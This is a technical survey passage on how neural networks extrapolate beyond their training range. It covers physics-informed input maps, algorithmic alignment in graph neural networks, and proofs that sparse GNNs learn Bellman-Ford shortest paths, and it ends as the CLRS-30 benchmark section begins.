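Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its distance a from its star and the star's mass M. Taking logarithms makes this relation linear, with log T equal to 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M plus a constant. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 known planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms gave coefficients of 1.493 and −0.493 and an error of 3.8%. An MLP had an error of 60.9% on the same logarithms and 79.0% on the raw values. Adding the star's radius and temperature raised the regression's error only to 4.4%, but leaving out the star's mass raised it to 21.2%.

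The same pattern appeared in a simulated chemical reaction whose rate depends on the product of two concentrations. With that product among the inputs, linear regression recovered the rate law exactly. An MLP with the same inputs had an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.4% when it used the raw concentrations.

In the DNA task, models trained only on yeast had to recognise stretches that code for proteins. The helpful features came from the genetic code, including its three-letter pattern and the rarity of "stop" triplets inside genes. On five other organisms, the model with these features ranked a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one 75–96% of the time. Models with standard inputs did so 45–82% of the time, where 50% is chance.

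The fourth case was detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the same kind of ranking score from 0.75 to 0.98. Standardising each image's colour channels did slightly better (0.987), so the physical model wasn't essential. The map helped here by moving the new hospital's images into the training range, and the target remained as nonlinear as before.

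### Correct features can still be too few or slightly wrong

Aguilar and colleagues also built a benchmark in which the correct map is known. The inputs are several angles between 0 and 2π, and the test inputs are angles from the same range with 2π added to each. Taking sines and cosines therefore brings every test input back inside the training range. When the target was the product of the sines of six angles, an MLP with these features trained on 729 examples did worse than predicting the average. Its R² rose to 0.70 with 4,096 examples and 0.99 with 15,625.

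Those numbers are 3, 4 and 5 raised to the sixth power, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of angles that interact. Accuracy was almost the same inside and outside the training range. The map had removed the need to extrapolate, but the network still had to learn an ordinary six-dimensional function.

If the map is slightly wrong, the network again extrapolates poorly. In a version with two angles, using a frequency 10% too low raised the error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258, about half of the 0.554 for raw inputs. Inside the range, the wrong frequency gave a lower error than the correct one (0.004 against 0.008). With four interacting angles, applying the correct map to only one, two or three of them was worse than applying no map.

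### Supplying the law of gravity

Xu and colleagues applied the idea to a graph neural network that predicts the motion of three stars. From the stars' masses, positions and velocities, the GNN predicts each star's velocity a moment later. For star u, this is approximately

vᵤ + dt · C · Σ m_w (x_w − xᵤ) / ‖x_w − xᵤ‖³, summed over the other stars w,

where v is velocity, m is mass, x is position, dt is the time step and C is a constant. In the usual setup the edges between stars carry no information, so the MLP inside the GNN has to learn the division by the cubed distance. Xu and colleagues calculated the whole expression after the Σ in advance and attached it to the edge. The GNN then only had to add up the edge values, multiply by a constant and add the old velocity, all of which are linear.

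In training, a central star had a mass of 100 kg, the others had at most 9 kg, and all were at least 30 m apart. One test doubled the range of masses. The other placed the stars 1 to 20 m apart, and at 1 m the pull is 900 times as strong as at 30 m. The new edge values improved the GNN's extrapolation in both tests and made less difference inside the training range.

The transformation can also be part of the network. Researchers tried cosine units as early as 1987, and Aguilar and colleagues mention an activation function that Ziyin and colleagues designed for periodic targets in 2020. For arithmetic, Xu and colleagues point to units from 2018 and 2020 that take logarithms, add, and exponentiate, which turns multiplication into a linear step.

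### Who supplies the map when nobody knows the answer

The edge values in the gravity experiment add no information, since they are computed from masses and positions that the GNN already had, but they encode almost all of Newton's law. An obvious objection is that anyone who knows enough to choose the right inputs hardly needs the network.

Choosing an input map requires knowing which family of functions the target belongs to, but not which member it is. Someone who guesses that orbital periods follow a power law can still learn the exponents from nearby planets. For periodic targets, the period must also be known, because the sine and cosine map fixes it and leaves only the wave's height and phase to be learned.

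A network could learn the map instead, but fitting the training data doesn't ensure that it learns the right one. Aguilar and colleagues trained transformers to predict a label that depends only on a position in a repeating cycle. With position features of the correct period, the error beyond the training length was at most 0.2%. When the network had to learn four frequencies, it fitted the training range perfectly, but its average error on later positions was between 33% and 67%, depending on the length of the cycle. Results varied so much between runs that the network probably found the period in some and missed it completely in others.

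Pretraining is a more promising source of such inputs. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on unlabelled data can teach a network useful nonlinear features beyond the labelled range, or give unfamiliar inputs representations close to familiar ones. This matters for hard problems because people can often collect them without being able to answer them.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, tested a version of this on materials. They took three GNNs pretrained on molecules attached to surfaces, froze their weights, and used their internal features as inputs to a simple regression. They trained the regression on alloys from a 2018 database, with formation energies up to 1.575 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and tested it on alloys added by 2021, with formation energies up to 4.416 eV per atom. On the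 alloys above the training maximum, the root-mean-square error was 0.881 eV per atom, compared with 2.262 for the same regression on hand-designed features and 2.778 for a pretrained GNN fine-tuned on the task.

The method didn't need a formula for formation energy, which partly answers the objection. But the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it combined three GNNs and the fine-tuned baseline used only one. The baseline was also less than half as accurate inside the training range, so poor extrapolation only partly explains its failure outside that range.

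The main regression was also nonlinear in the features. It used a kernel that measures similarity to the training examples, and its predictions return to a constant for inputs unlike any of them. The new alloys had energies far outside the training range, but their features must have been fairly close to those of known alloys. A linear regression on the same features could also predict energies beyond the training range.

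Good results outside the training range don't show whether pretraining gave a model the right structure or a bias that happened to suit the test. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine wave from raw data with an error of only 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it data from the Taylor polynomial instead, it still predicted a sine wave, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial.

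In a less artificial example from the materials study, Sugiura and Mizoguchi also tested their method on layered compounds whose host material was absent from the training data. It worked well for most hosts but made unusually large errors on graphite. Carbon was common in both the pretraining and the training data, but graphite was the only electrically neutral host in the dataset, and its electrons behave differently from those in the other hosts. Sugiura and Mizoguchi found these errors by comparing the predictions with known energies, which a developer would not have for a new material.

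## When a graph network's structure matches an algorithm

In the gravity experiment, Xu and colleagues could compute the nonlinear part of the task before the network ran, because it depended only on the stars' masses and positions. This isn't possible for many tasks. For example, finding the shortest route between two towns requires comparing partial routes, which are only produced during the calculation. The designer can instead build the comparison into the network, so that its trained parts only have to learn simple steps.

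### Fewer examples inside the training range

This approach grew out of an earlier paper by the same six researchers, *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019). They wanted to explain why GNNs learn many reasoning tasks far better than MLPs do, even though a large enough MLP can represent anything a GNN can. Their explanation was algorithmic alignment, a match between a network's modules (the MLPs inside it) and the steps of an algorithm that solves the task.

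The definition counts training examples. Let C(f, ε, δ) be the sample complexity of a function f, the smallest number of examples from which a module learns f to within ε on more than a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. Suppose a network has n modules, and that putting the functions f₁ to fₙ in their place would make the network compute the target g. The network then aligns with g at level M if

n · max C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M, with the maximum taken over the n functions.

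A small M means that the task splits into a few steps, each easy to learn. For example, suppose the task is to sum (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs among ℓ objects. A GNN applies the same MLP to every pair and adds up the results, so the MLP only has to learn one squared difference. A single MLP that receives all the objects at once has to learn the squared difference separately for each pair, so the bound on the number of examples is larger by a factor of order ℓ², or about 625 for 25 objects.

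Xu and colleagues prove that a network aligned at level M can learn the whole task from M examples, with an error still of order ε. Each module receives slightly wrong inputs from the one before, but the error stays small if small changes in a module's inputs change its outputs only slightly. The proof also assumes that each module trains separately, with correct labels for its intermediate result. Real datasets rarely contain such labels, and the experiments did not use them.

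In one experiment, an MLP had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of 25 treasures, and it was right 9% of the time. When the treasures were sorted by value, it was always right, because only a subtraction remained. Another experiment used a game in which a player fights monsters of rising level, and each fight adds a penalty equal to the distance travelled times the difference in level. Finding the way to a given monster with the smallest total penalty is a shortest-path problem. GNNs were right 94% of the time with four rounds of updates and 95% with seven, while less structured networks did much worse.

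Like the training games, the test games had ten monsters on a map of the same size. The definition also covers only the training distribution, since that is where it measures error. The definition allows a module's function to be nonlinear if it is easy to learn, and ReLU MLPs rarely extrapolate such functions.

### When each module has only a linear function to learn

Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition for extrapolation, linear algorithmic alignment. Suppose that replacing a network's m modules with some linear functions g₁ to gₘ would make it compute the target f. They hypothesized that for any ε > 0 there is a training set, confined to part of the input space, from which the network learns f to within ε on the whole space when trained by gradient descent with squared loss.

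Their main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which dates from 1958. Let dₖ(u) be the length of the shortest route from a source to node u that uses at most k edges, and let w(v,u) be the length of the edge from v to u. The algorithm repeats the update

dₖ(u) = min [ dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v,u) ], taken over all neighbours v of u.

A GNN with minimum aggregation computes

hₖ(u) = min MLPₖ( hₖ₋₁(u), hₖ₋₁(v), w(v,u) ), taken over the same neighbours.

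The two updates are identical if the MLP ignores its first input and adds the other two. Addition is linear, and no module has to learn the minimum because it is part of the architecture.

The example graph has a source S, a target T and two nodes between them, A and B. The edges are S–A (length 2), S–B (5), A–B (1), A–T (5) and B–T (1). Each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so its value never increases, and 100 means "not reached yet".

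| Round | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In round 2, B receives 0 + 5 from S and 2 + 1 from A, and keeps the smaller value, 3. In the same round, T receives 2 + 5 from A and 5 + 1 from B, and keeps 6. In round 3, B uses its new, shorter distance to send T 3 + 1, and T ends with the correct distance of 4.

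If every edge is ten times as long, a module that has learned addition sends T the messages 20 + 50 = 70 and 30 + 10 = 40 in the last round. The minimum is 40, which is correct. The module still adds correctly even if these inputs are far outside its training range, because addition is linear and the module extrapolates linearly.

### Why adding the messages fails on longer edges

Suppose the GNN adds its messages instead of taking the minimum. In the last round on the original graph, T receives 7 from A and 4 from B (leaving out its own value). If the modules are linear, only their total, 11, remains. Messages of 10 and 1, or 5 and 6, have the same total, so no later step can recover the smaller message.

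A sum can still approximate a minimum if the module transforms each message nonlinearly first. For example,

−log( e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁴ ) ≈ 3.95,

which is close to 4. Xu and colleagues mention the corresponding formula for a maximum. Their GNNs for the monster game used sums, so they presumably learned something of this kind, and inside the training range it worked well.

It breaks down on longer edges. Suppose neither of two messages exceeds 10 in training. One module has learned e⁻ᵐ for a message m and the next has learned −log, both perfectly within their training ranges. Beyond those ranges, each continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. For the messages 70 and 40, the network then outputs 54.3, close to their average of 55, instead of the minimum, 40. Once both modules are linear, the network gives every message the same weight, so it can't single out the smallest.

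Real modules would not fit these curves exactly or become linear exactly at the edge of the training range, so 54.3 is only an illustration. The survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) draws the same conclusion from the straight-line theorem, and adds that the GNNs that extrapolated on shortest paths had the nonlinear part built into their aggregation.

Minimum aggregation alone wouldn't be enough for the monster game. The cost of a fight is the product of distance and level difference, so the module would still have to learn a nonlinear function. To satisfy the stricter condition, the designer would also have to compute each cost in advance and attach it to the edge, as in the gravity experiment.

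### A theorem for the maximum degree

Xu and colleagues proved their hypothesis for one task, finding a graph's maximum degree, which is the largest number of neighbours any node has. If all nodes start with the same feature, one round of sum aggregation gives each node a multiple of its number of neighbours. The only remaining nonlinear step is comparing the nodes, which a readout can do by taking a maximum.

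The theorem has a condition on the training graphs. For each of them, let D be the maximum degree and N the number of nodes that have it, and let d be the minimum degree and n the number of nodes that have that. Each graph then gives a vector

(D, d, D·N, d·n).

If these vectors span four-dimensional space, a one-layer GNN with a maximum readout, trained with squared loss in the NTK regime, learns to compute the maximum degree of any graph, including graphs much larger than those in its training set.

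The minimum degree matters because of negative weights. A unit that multiplies each degree by 2 has its largest value at the node with the most neighbours, while one that multiplies by −2 has its largest value at the node with the fewest. The readout therefore passes on a mixture of D and d, and the network has to learn from the training graphs that only D matters.

Four very small graphs meet the condition:

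- a star with three leaves: (3, 1, 3, 3)
- a path of four nodes: (2, 1, 4, 2)
- a triangle: (2, 2, 6, 6)
- a triangle with one extra node attached to a corner: (3, 1, 3, 1)

No combination of three of these vectors gives the fourth, so an idealised GNN trained on these graphs alone would be correct on a graph of a million nodes. The network in the proof has no ReLU units, so its modules are already linear. The theorem therefore concerns whether the training data determine the right linear functions, and it doesn't show that a nonlinear module would learn a linear function.

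A corollary shows that GNNs that use sums for both aggregation and readout do not extrapolate on this task. With one round and identical features, every message is the same, so the total over all nodes is proportional to the number of edges. The final MLP must compute the maximum degree from that total. The star and the path in the list above both have three edges but different maximum degrees, so no function of the edge count is right for every graph.

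Even where the edge count determines the maximum degree, the network has to follow a curve. A complete graph, in which every node is joined to every other, has 435 edges and a maximum degree of 29 when it has 30 nodes. With 100 nodes, it has 4,950 edges and a maximum degree of 99. A straight line that continues the curve's slope at 30 nodes predicts a maximum degree of 182 for the 100-node graph.

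### The experiments on degrees and shortest paths

Xu and colleagues tested both tasks with ordinary finite networks. Earlier experiments had varied only the size of the graphs, but theirs also varied the graphs' structure, edge weights and node features.

| | Maximum degree | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | 5,000, with 20–30 nodes | 10,000, with 20–40 nodes |
| Test graphs | 2,500, with 50–100 nodes | 2,500, with 50–70 nodes |
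| Edge weights | none | 1 to 5 in training, up to 10 in the harder test |
| Irrelevant node features | none, or random numbers within ±5 in training and up to ±10 in the harder test | random numbers within ±5 |
| Rounds of updates | 1 | 3 |

The GNNs with a built-in maximum or minimum had average errors of 0.0% on both maximum degree and shortest paths, inside and outside the training range. With sums, the error rose from 6.5% inside the range to 70.6% outside it on maximum degree, and from 6.1% to 43.8% on shortest paths.

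These results depend on the training graphs. In a further comparison, each network was trained on a single family of graphs. All the test graphs were random graphs, in which any two nodes were joined with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The table gives the average percentage error on them.

| Training family | Max. degree, maximum readout | Same, with irrelevant features | Max. degree, sum readout | Shortest path, minimum |
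|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 94.5 | 94.2 | 97.2 | 33.6 |
| Cycles | 6.4 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 13.8 |
| Ladders | 11.0 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 11.6 |
| 4-regular (every node has 4 neighbours) | 12.5 | 75.7 | 78.3 | 0.4 |
| Trees | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3,099.6 | 19.3 |
| Dense random graphs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 2.4 |
| Complete graphs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 107.2 | 8.9 |
| Random graphs of all densities | 0.0 | 0.1 | 79.5 | 0.0 |

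The first four families were poor training data for maximum degree, as the theorem suggests. Every path or cycle in the training set has a maximum degree of 2, so a network trained on either family can reach zero training error by always outputting 2. Such a network would have an error of roughly 94% on the test graphs, which matches the error of the networks trained on paths.

Training on cycles with identical node features gave an error of only 6.4%, although their labels never varied either. The network's output probably grew with the number of neighbours because its messages did, and nothing in training corrected this. Adding random features removed this lucky result.

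Xu and colleagues list complete graphs among the families for which the theorem predicts success, but D and d are always equal in a complete graph, so the vectors can't span four dimensions. The network still extrapolated almost perfectly, so the condition, though sufficient for extrapolation, is evidently not necessary.

Trees were excellent training data for maximum degree but poor for shortest paths, and the reverse was true of 4-regular graphs. When Xu and colleagues trained on random graphs and varied the probability of an edge from 0.05 to 1, the error on shortest paths was high for very sparse and very dense training graphs and low in between.

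They suggest that networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs learn degenerate solutions. For sparse graphs, this is likely because two nodes often have only one direct route between them, so the training labels rarely depend on comparing routes. A dense graph has so many routes that the shortest one nearly always consists of short edges, so the labels carry little information about how to add long ones.

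The shortest-path test was also easier than the graph sizes suggest, because Xu and colleagues chose source and target nodes at most three edges apart in both training and testing, so three rounds of updates were enough. The larger graphs had more routes to compare, and the harder test had heavier edges, but no test required a longer chain of steps than training did. Size generalization, which means performing correctly on inputs with more items than any in training, often does require a longer chain, and a small error in a module can then build up. If each round multiplies the distance by 1.01, three rounds increase it by about 3%, but a hundred rounds multiply it by about 2.7.

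### What the designer has to know

The objection to hand-chosen inputs also applies to hand-chosen architectures. Someone who builds a minimum into a GNN for shortest paths already knows most of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, and the network only has to learn an addition. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinear step often takes expertise in the subject or a search over architectures.

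A search could have succeeded on the two tasks because the GNNs with the right aggregation were also more accurate inside the training range. But the wrong choice can also be more accurate inside that range, as the slightly wrong sine frequency was.

Later work has mostly started from a known algorithm. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) builds a GNN around the primal-dual method, a standard technique for optimisation problems. It reports strong results on larger instances of its tasks, which include NP-hard problems (for which nobody knows a fast exact algorithm). *Learning Repetition-Invariant Representations for Polymer Informatics* (2025) argues that existing aligned models remain confined to synthetic benchmarks. It tries to extend the idea to polymers (long chains of repeating chemical units) by matching each round of updates to an algorithm for spanning trees, though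 the designers still had to decide that this algorithm suited the chemistry.

The evidence for the general hypothesis is also limited. The maximum-degree proof covers a task with one round of updates and one comparison, and the same paper's support for shortest paths is experimental. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) later gave a guarantee for shortest paths in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. According to *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the theory in this area is still specific to particular architectures and types of algorithm.

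Even if the hypothesis is true in general, it implies only that some suitable training set exists. A developer with a fixed collection of easy problems would still need to know whether that collection is suitable. In the table, the same minimum-aggregation GNN had an error of 0.0% or 33.6% depending on the training graphs. Validation graphs from the same family as the training graphs wouldn't reveal the problem.

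The labels in these experiments give only the final answer for a whole graph, so a module can learn a wrong step that fits the training data as well as the right one. Inspecting the trained network might reveal the error. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the individual units that carry out a computation in a GNN trained on algorithmic tasks. If the designer knows which step a module should have learned, such a method offers a way to check for it without labels for larger graphs.

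## A proof that small graphs can teach shortest paths

A network with a suitable architecture can still learn a wrong step that happens to fit its training graphs. Nerem and colleagues found conditions that rule this out for shortest paths. Their GNN uses minimum aggregation, its training set includes a few specially chosen small graphs, and its loss penalizes every nonzero weight. They proved that any such network whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible value carries out Bellman–Ford updates correctly on graphs with any number of nodes.

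### Eight training graphs and five weights

They start with a network that has one round of updates and only five weights, p, q, b, s and t:

m(v) = min ReLU( p·x(u) + q·w(u,v) + b ), taken over all neighbours u of v

h(v) = ReLU( s·m(v) + t )

A correct Bellman–Ford step would give h(v) = min [ x(u) + w(u,v) ], where x(u) is node u's current distance from the source and w(u,v) is the length of the edge between u and v. Each node again counts as its own neighbour at distance 0.

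Four of the eight training graphs are single edges of length 2, 4, 6 and 8. The source starts at 0 and the other node at β, a large number that means "not reached yet". After one step, the other node's value should equal the edge length. The remaining four graphs are two-edge paths, with a first edge of length 10, 12, 14 or 16 and a second of length 0. The middle node starts at its correct distance. The end node starts at β and should take on the middle node's value.

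Suppose the network fits all eight graphs perfectly. On a single edge of length a, the far node receives ReLU(qa + b) from the source and ReLU(pβ + b) from itself. The second message is the same in all four graphs. If it were the minimum in two of them, the network would give both the same output, but their labels differ. So it is the minimum in at most one graph. For the same reason, the ReLU can cut the source's message to zero in at most one of the others. That leaves at least two graphs in which

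sq·a + (sb + t) = a.

If a linear function of a equals a at two different values of a, its slope is 1 and its intercept is 0, so sq = 1 and sb + t = 0. The same argument applied to the two-edge paths gives sp = 1.

The signs still matter. If s were negative, p and q would be negative too, and the message containing β would be the smallest in all four single-edge graphs, which is impossible. If b were negative, the source would output t = −sb, which is positive, but its label is 0. (The preprint makes this last point with an edge of length 0 that isn't among the eight graphs. The source's own label does the same job.) With s, p and q positive and b not negative, the ReLUs have no effect on distances and edge lengths, and

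h(v) = min [ x(u) + w(u,v) ] + sb + t = min [ x(u) + w(u,v) ].

The result also covers networks that fit the eight training graphs only approximately. If every output on those graphs is within ε/20 of its label, for some ε below 1, then on any other graph the output lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε, where d is the correct value. For example, if all training errors are below 0.0005, a distance of 1,000 comes out between 989.99 and 1,010.01. When Nerem and colleagues trained this network by gradient descent, the weights converged to the predicted values and the test error fell to 0.18%.

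### A charge for every weight

Practical GNNs have far more than five weights, so x and x + c·max(0, x − 1) can again both fit the training graphs. Penalizing each nonzero weight removes this ambiguity, because a spare unit that outputs zero on every training graph increases the loss without improving the fit.

The main theorem covers a GNN with L rounds that learns K steps of Bellman–Ford, where L is at least K. Each round has one MLP that computes the messages and another that updates the node after the minimum. Both have m layers of any width. The loss is

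average absolute error + η · (number of nonzero weights).

Let S = mL + mK + K, and let M be the number of nodes in the training graphs that the source can reach. Suppose η is below 1/(2MS) and the loss is within ε of its global minimum, with ε below η. Then the output h at every node of every admissible graph satisfies

(1 − Mε)·d ≤ h ≤ (1 + Mε)·d,

where d is the K-step distance, meaning the length of the shortest route with at most K edges. A graph is admissible if it has no negative edges and its total edge length is below β. The conditions force Mε below 1/(2S), so with S = 6, for example, the error is always under 9%.

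The required training graphs are a single edge, a two-edge path, a set of paths with K + 1 edges, and one graph shaped like a ladder with crossed rungs. By the definitions in the preprint's proof, that makes 18 graphs for K = 2, each with at most six nodes, and 234 for K = 10.

### Why the cheapest network has to be Bellman–Ford

The network can implement Bellman–Ford with only S nonzero weights. Each of the L update MLPs needs one weight in each of its m layers to pass on a single number. In K of the rounds, the message MLP also needs one weight per layer, plus an extra one in its first layer because it adds two inputs. With two rounds, two steps and one-layer MLPs, the total is six, however wide the network is. Setting these weights to 1 gives no errors, so the loss is ηS.

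A network with fewer nonzero weights can't fit the training graphs. In the single-edge graph, the two nodes should end with the values 0 and 1. If any update MLP had a layer with no nonzero weights, it would give both nodes the same value. Because the graph is symmetric, no later round could give them different values.

The crossed ladder shows why K rounds must use both the neighbours' values and the edge lengths. It has two rows of nodes, v₀ to v_K and u₀ to u_K, with edges of length 0 along the rows and diagonal edges of length 1 between them. The source is v₀, so the correct distances are 0 for v_K and 1 for u_K. After the first pair, v_k and u_k have the same neighbours and the same collection of edge lengths, and differ only in which length leads to which neighbour. A message MLP that ignores either input can't tell them apart. Each round that uses both can separate one more pair.

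The proof follows from these observations and the size of η. If a network gives the same output to two nodes whose labels differ by 1, its average error is at least 1/M. That is more than the penalty for all S weights plus ε, so no network near the minimum does this. An unnecessary weight adds a penalty of η, which is also more than ε. Every network near the minimum therefore has exactly S nonzero weights, in the same arrangement as Bellman–Ford.

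With so few weights, each node carries only one number from round to round. The weights must also be positive, since a negative one would let a ReLU turn a distance that should be 1 into 0. The whole network then reduces to

hₖ(v) = μₖ · min [ hₖ₋₁(u) + νₖ·w(u,v) ], for k = 1 to K.

Setting every μ and ν to 1 gives Bellman–Ford, but other values work too. A network can double all distances in the first round and halve them in the second (μ₁ = 2, ν₁ = 1, μ₂ = ½, ν₂ = 2). The final output depends only on the total factor applied to each length, which is c₀ = μ₁·…·μ_K for the starting values and cₖ = νₖ·μₖ·…·μ_K for an edge used in round k.

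The paths with K + 1 edges pin down these factors. The first edge has length a, one later edge has length b, and the rest have length 0. The node after the first edge starts with its correct distance, a. The output at the end of the path is c₀a + cₖb, and the label is a + b. Take two paths that differ only in b, which is 0 in one and 2K + 1 in the other. The errors on the whole training set sum to at most Mε, so

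|cₖ − 1| · (2K + 1) ≤ Mε.

Two paths that differ only in a give |c₀ − 1| ≤ Mε. (The minimum could pick a wrong message on some paths, but the output would then not depend on a. This can happen for at most K values of a, and the training set uses 2K + 1.)

On any graph, the network's output at a node is the smallest total over all routes of K steps, with each length multiplied by its factor. Every factor is within Mε of 1, so each total, including the smallest, is off by at most that proportion. Errors don't build up over the K rounds because the training paths constrain the products of the coefficients as well as the individual coefficients. The preprint's appendix bounds the errors on the two paths separately and gets the weaker bound 2Mε. This proof uses the sum of the errors, which gives the Mε in the theorem.

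### What gradient descent finds

Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, because a small change to a weight usually leaves that number the same. Nerem and colleagues instead used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two penalties lead to different minima. Suppose a single weight w should equal 1 and λ is small. Minimising (w − 1)² + λ|w| gives w = 1 − λ/2, whereas penalising the number of nonzero weights leaves the minimum at w = 1, because that penalty is the same at 0.9 as at 1.

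The L1 penalty still helped in all four configurations tested. The table gives the average relative error on random graphs with 1,000 nodes, averaging five neighbours per node.

| Network | Steps learned | Without penalty | With L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 0.71% | 0.006% |
| Two rounds, one number per node between them | 1 | 5.6% | 0.21% |
| Two rounds, one number per node between them | 2 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
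| Two rounds, eight numbers per node between them | 2 | 1.8% | 0.35% |

The errors were almost the same on graphs with 100 and 500 nodes. This is limited evidence of extrapolation to larger graphs, because the average number of neighbours stayed at five and a two-step output depends only on nodes within two edges. On a second test set of small cycles, dense random graphs and complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, the last network in the table had an error of 0.6% with the penalty and 28.8% without it. The one-round network had errors of 0.008% and 21.2%, even though both versions had the same training error of 0.002.

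With the penalty, the weights of the two-step network came close to the solution in the proof. The first round multiplied distances by some number, and the second divided by it. Nerem and colleagues added eight more paths to the training set for networks that learned two steps, because this helped the networks converge.

A penalty isn't always necessary, since Xu and colleagues' GNNs extrapolated on shortest paths without one, though from far more training graphs. L1 also isn't always a good substitute for a count. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). Training with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty (on squared weights) or no penalty moved networks away from perfect solutions, even when training started from those solutions. Penalising both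 the network's errors and the length of its full description favoured the perfect solutions.

### What the guarantee covers

In the preprint's abstract, Nerem and colleagues wrote that their GNNs extrapolate to "arbitrary shortest-path problems, including instances of any size". In the abstract of the version published at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, they claim only that the network computes K-step distances up to an error of order ε. The theorem covers graphs with any number of nodes, but a K-step distance is the true distance only if the shortest route has at most K edges. In a random graph where nodes have five neighbours, a two-step network can reach only about 30 nodes from the source, whether the graph has a thousand nodes or a million. Longer routes require running the network repeatedly.

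The limit on total edge length is less serious. The error bound is proportional to distance, so a user can divide all the edge lengths in a large graph by a constant to meet the limit, then multiply the computed distances by the same constant.

The choice of training graphs is a bigger restriction. Someone had to know Bellman–Ford to design the crossed ladder and to supply paths with some distances already filled in. A developer can add other graphs, but each one increases M, which weakens the bound and requires a smaller η.

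The theorem also doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum. But the minimum loss is known to be ηS, so a developer can check whether a trained network is close enough to it without testing the network on large graphs. Nerem and colleagues report that their L1-trained networks met the condition. For this one algorithm, a developer can therefore use a measurement on small problems to certify answers to larger ones, which ordinary validation on small problems doesn't allow.

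### Proofs for other algorithms

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, replaced the count with a weighted L1 penalty that gradient descent can minimise. It also reduced the training set to K + 1 paths, but the penalty's strength and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with K. On graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes, networks trained with this penalty had a test error of about 0.003, compared with about 0.006 for an ordinary L1 penalty.

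They also proved a more general theorem by a different route. Suppose every possible graph is within distance r of some graph in a finite training set, under a suitable measure of distance. Suppose also that the outputs of the network and of the target algorithm each change by at most B per unit of distance. Then the error on any graph is at most the largest training error plus 2Br. With B = 2, r = 0.01 and a largest training error of 0.01, the bound is 0.05. A penalty limits the network's rate of change. The measure of distance counts only differences that can affect the network's output, so a huge graph can be close to a small one, and the problem becomes interpolation.

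This theorem applies to several algorithms when node features and edge lengths are bounded. One is PageRank, which scores web pages by their links. Its error after K rounds is at most ξᴷ, where ξ is the damping factor, a constant. At ξ = 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size, so the limit on steps that restricts the shortest-path guarantee does not apply to PageRank. The theorem also covers an algorithm for the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. That guarantee holds for any weight limit but only for a bounded number of items.

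The theorem doesn't cover tasks such as counting a node's neighbours, because that number has no upper limit and so no finite set of graphs comes close to all graphs. A task that fails this condition can still be learnable, as Xu and colleagues' theorem for the maximum degree shows. Wittig and colleagues also acknowledge that finding the required training graphs can take a lot of computation, and that they have no proof that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss.

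*Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) is closer to the original method. It uses a sparse GNN to learn a finite-volume scheme, a standard way to simulate physical flows between the cells of a mesh. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 paper's guarantee as similar to the one for shortest paths, with the same gap: neither proves that standard training gets near the minimum.

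They close that gap for infinitely wide networks, where NTK theory gives the outcome of training. They train many MLPs on the individual instructions a node must follow, average their predictions, and use the result at every node of a GNN. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 stops small errors from accumulating. The method covers Bellman–Ford, breadth-first and depth-first search, and any other algorithm in which nodes work in rounds and exchange messages with their neighbours. It requires limits on each node's memory and number of neighbours, and sometimes on the size of the graph. The training examples contain every instruction of the algorithm, so the designer must know the whole algorithm in advance.

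Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, studied what a preference for simple solutions can achieve without such knowledge. Their idealised learner has unlimited computing power. It receives the correct labels for all strings of 0s and 1s up to some length and picks the simplest rule that fits. If the true rule is a finite automaton (a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states) with c states, training on strings up to length 2c − 2 is enough for the learner to label every longer string correctly. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s takes two states, so the seven strings of length 0 to 2 suffice. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets, the learner also succeeds once the training strings are long enough, but no computable formula gives a sufficient length from the size of the grammar.

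## How well trained networks run textbook algorithms on larger inputs

Proofs like the one for shortest paths exist for only a few algorithms. For the rest, researchers train a network on small inputs and count its mistakes on larger ones. The standard test is CLRS-30, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022. It covers thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. They sort and search lists, find routes through graphs, match strings, solve geometric problems and use dynamic programming, which fills in tables of partial answers. Training inputs have at most 16 items, such as the numbers in a list or the nodes of a graph, and test inputs have 64.

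The training data also contain hints, which are labels for the algorithm's intermediate states. Researchers can train a network either on the hints and the final answers, or on the final answers alone. The network receives neither during the test.

### From a list of numbers to a score

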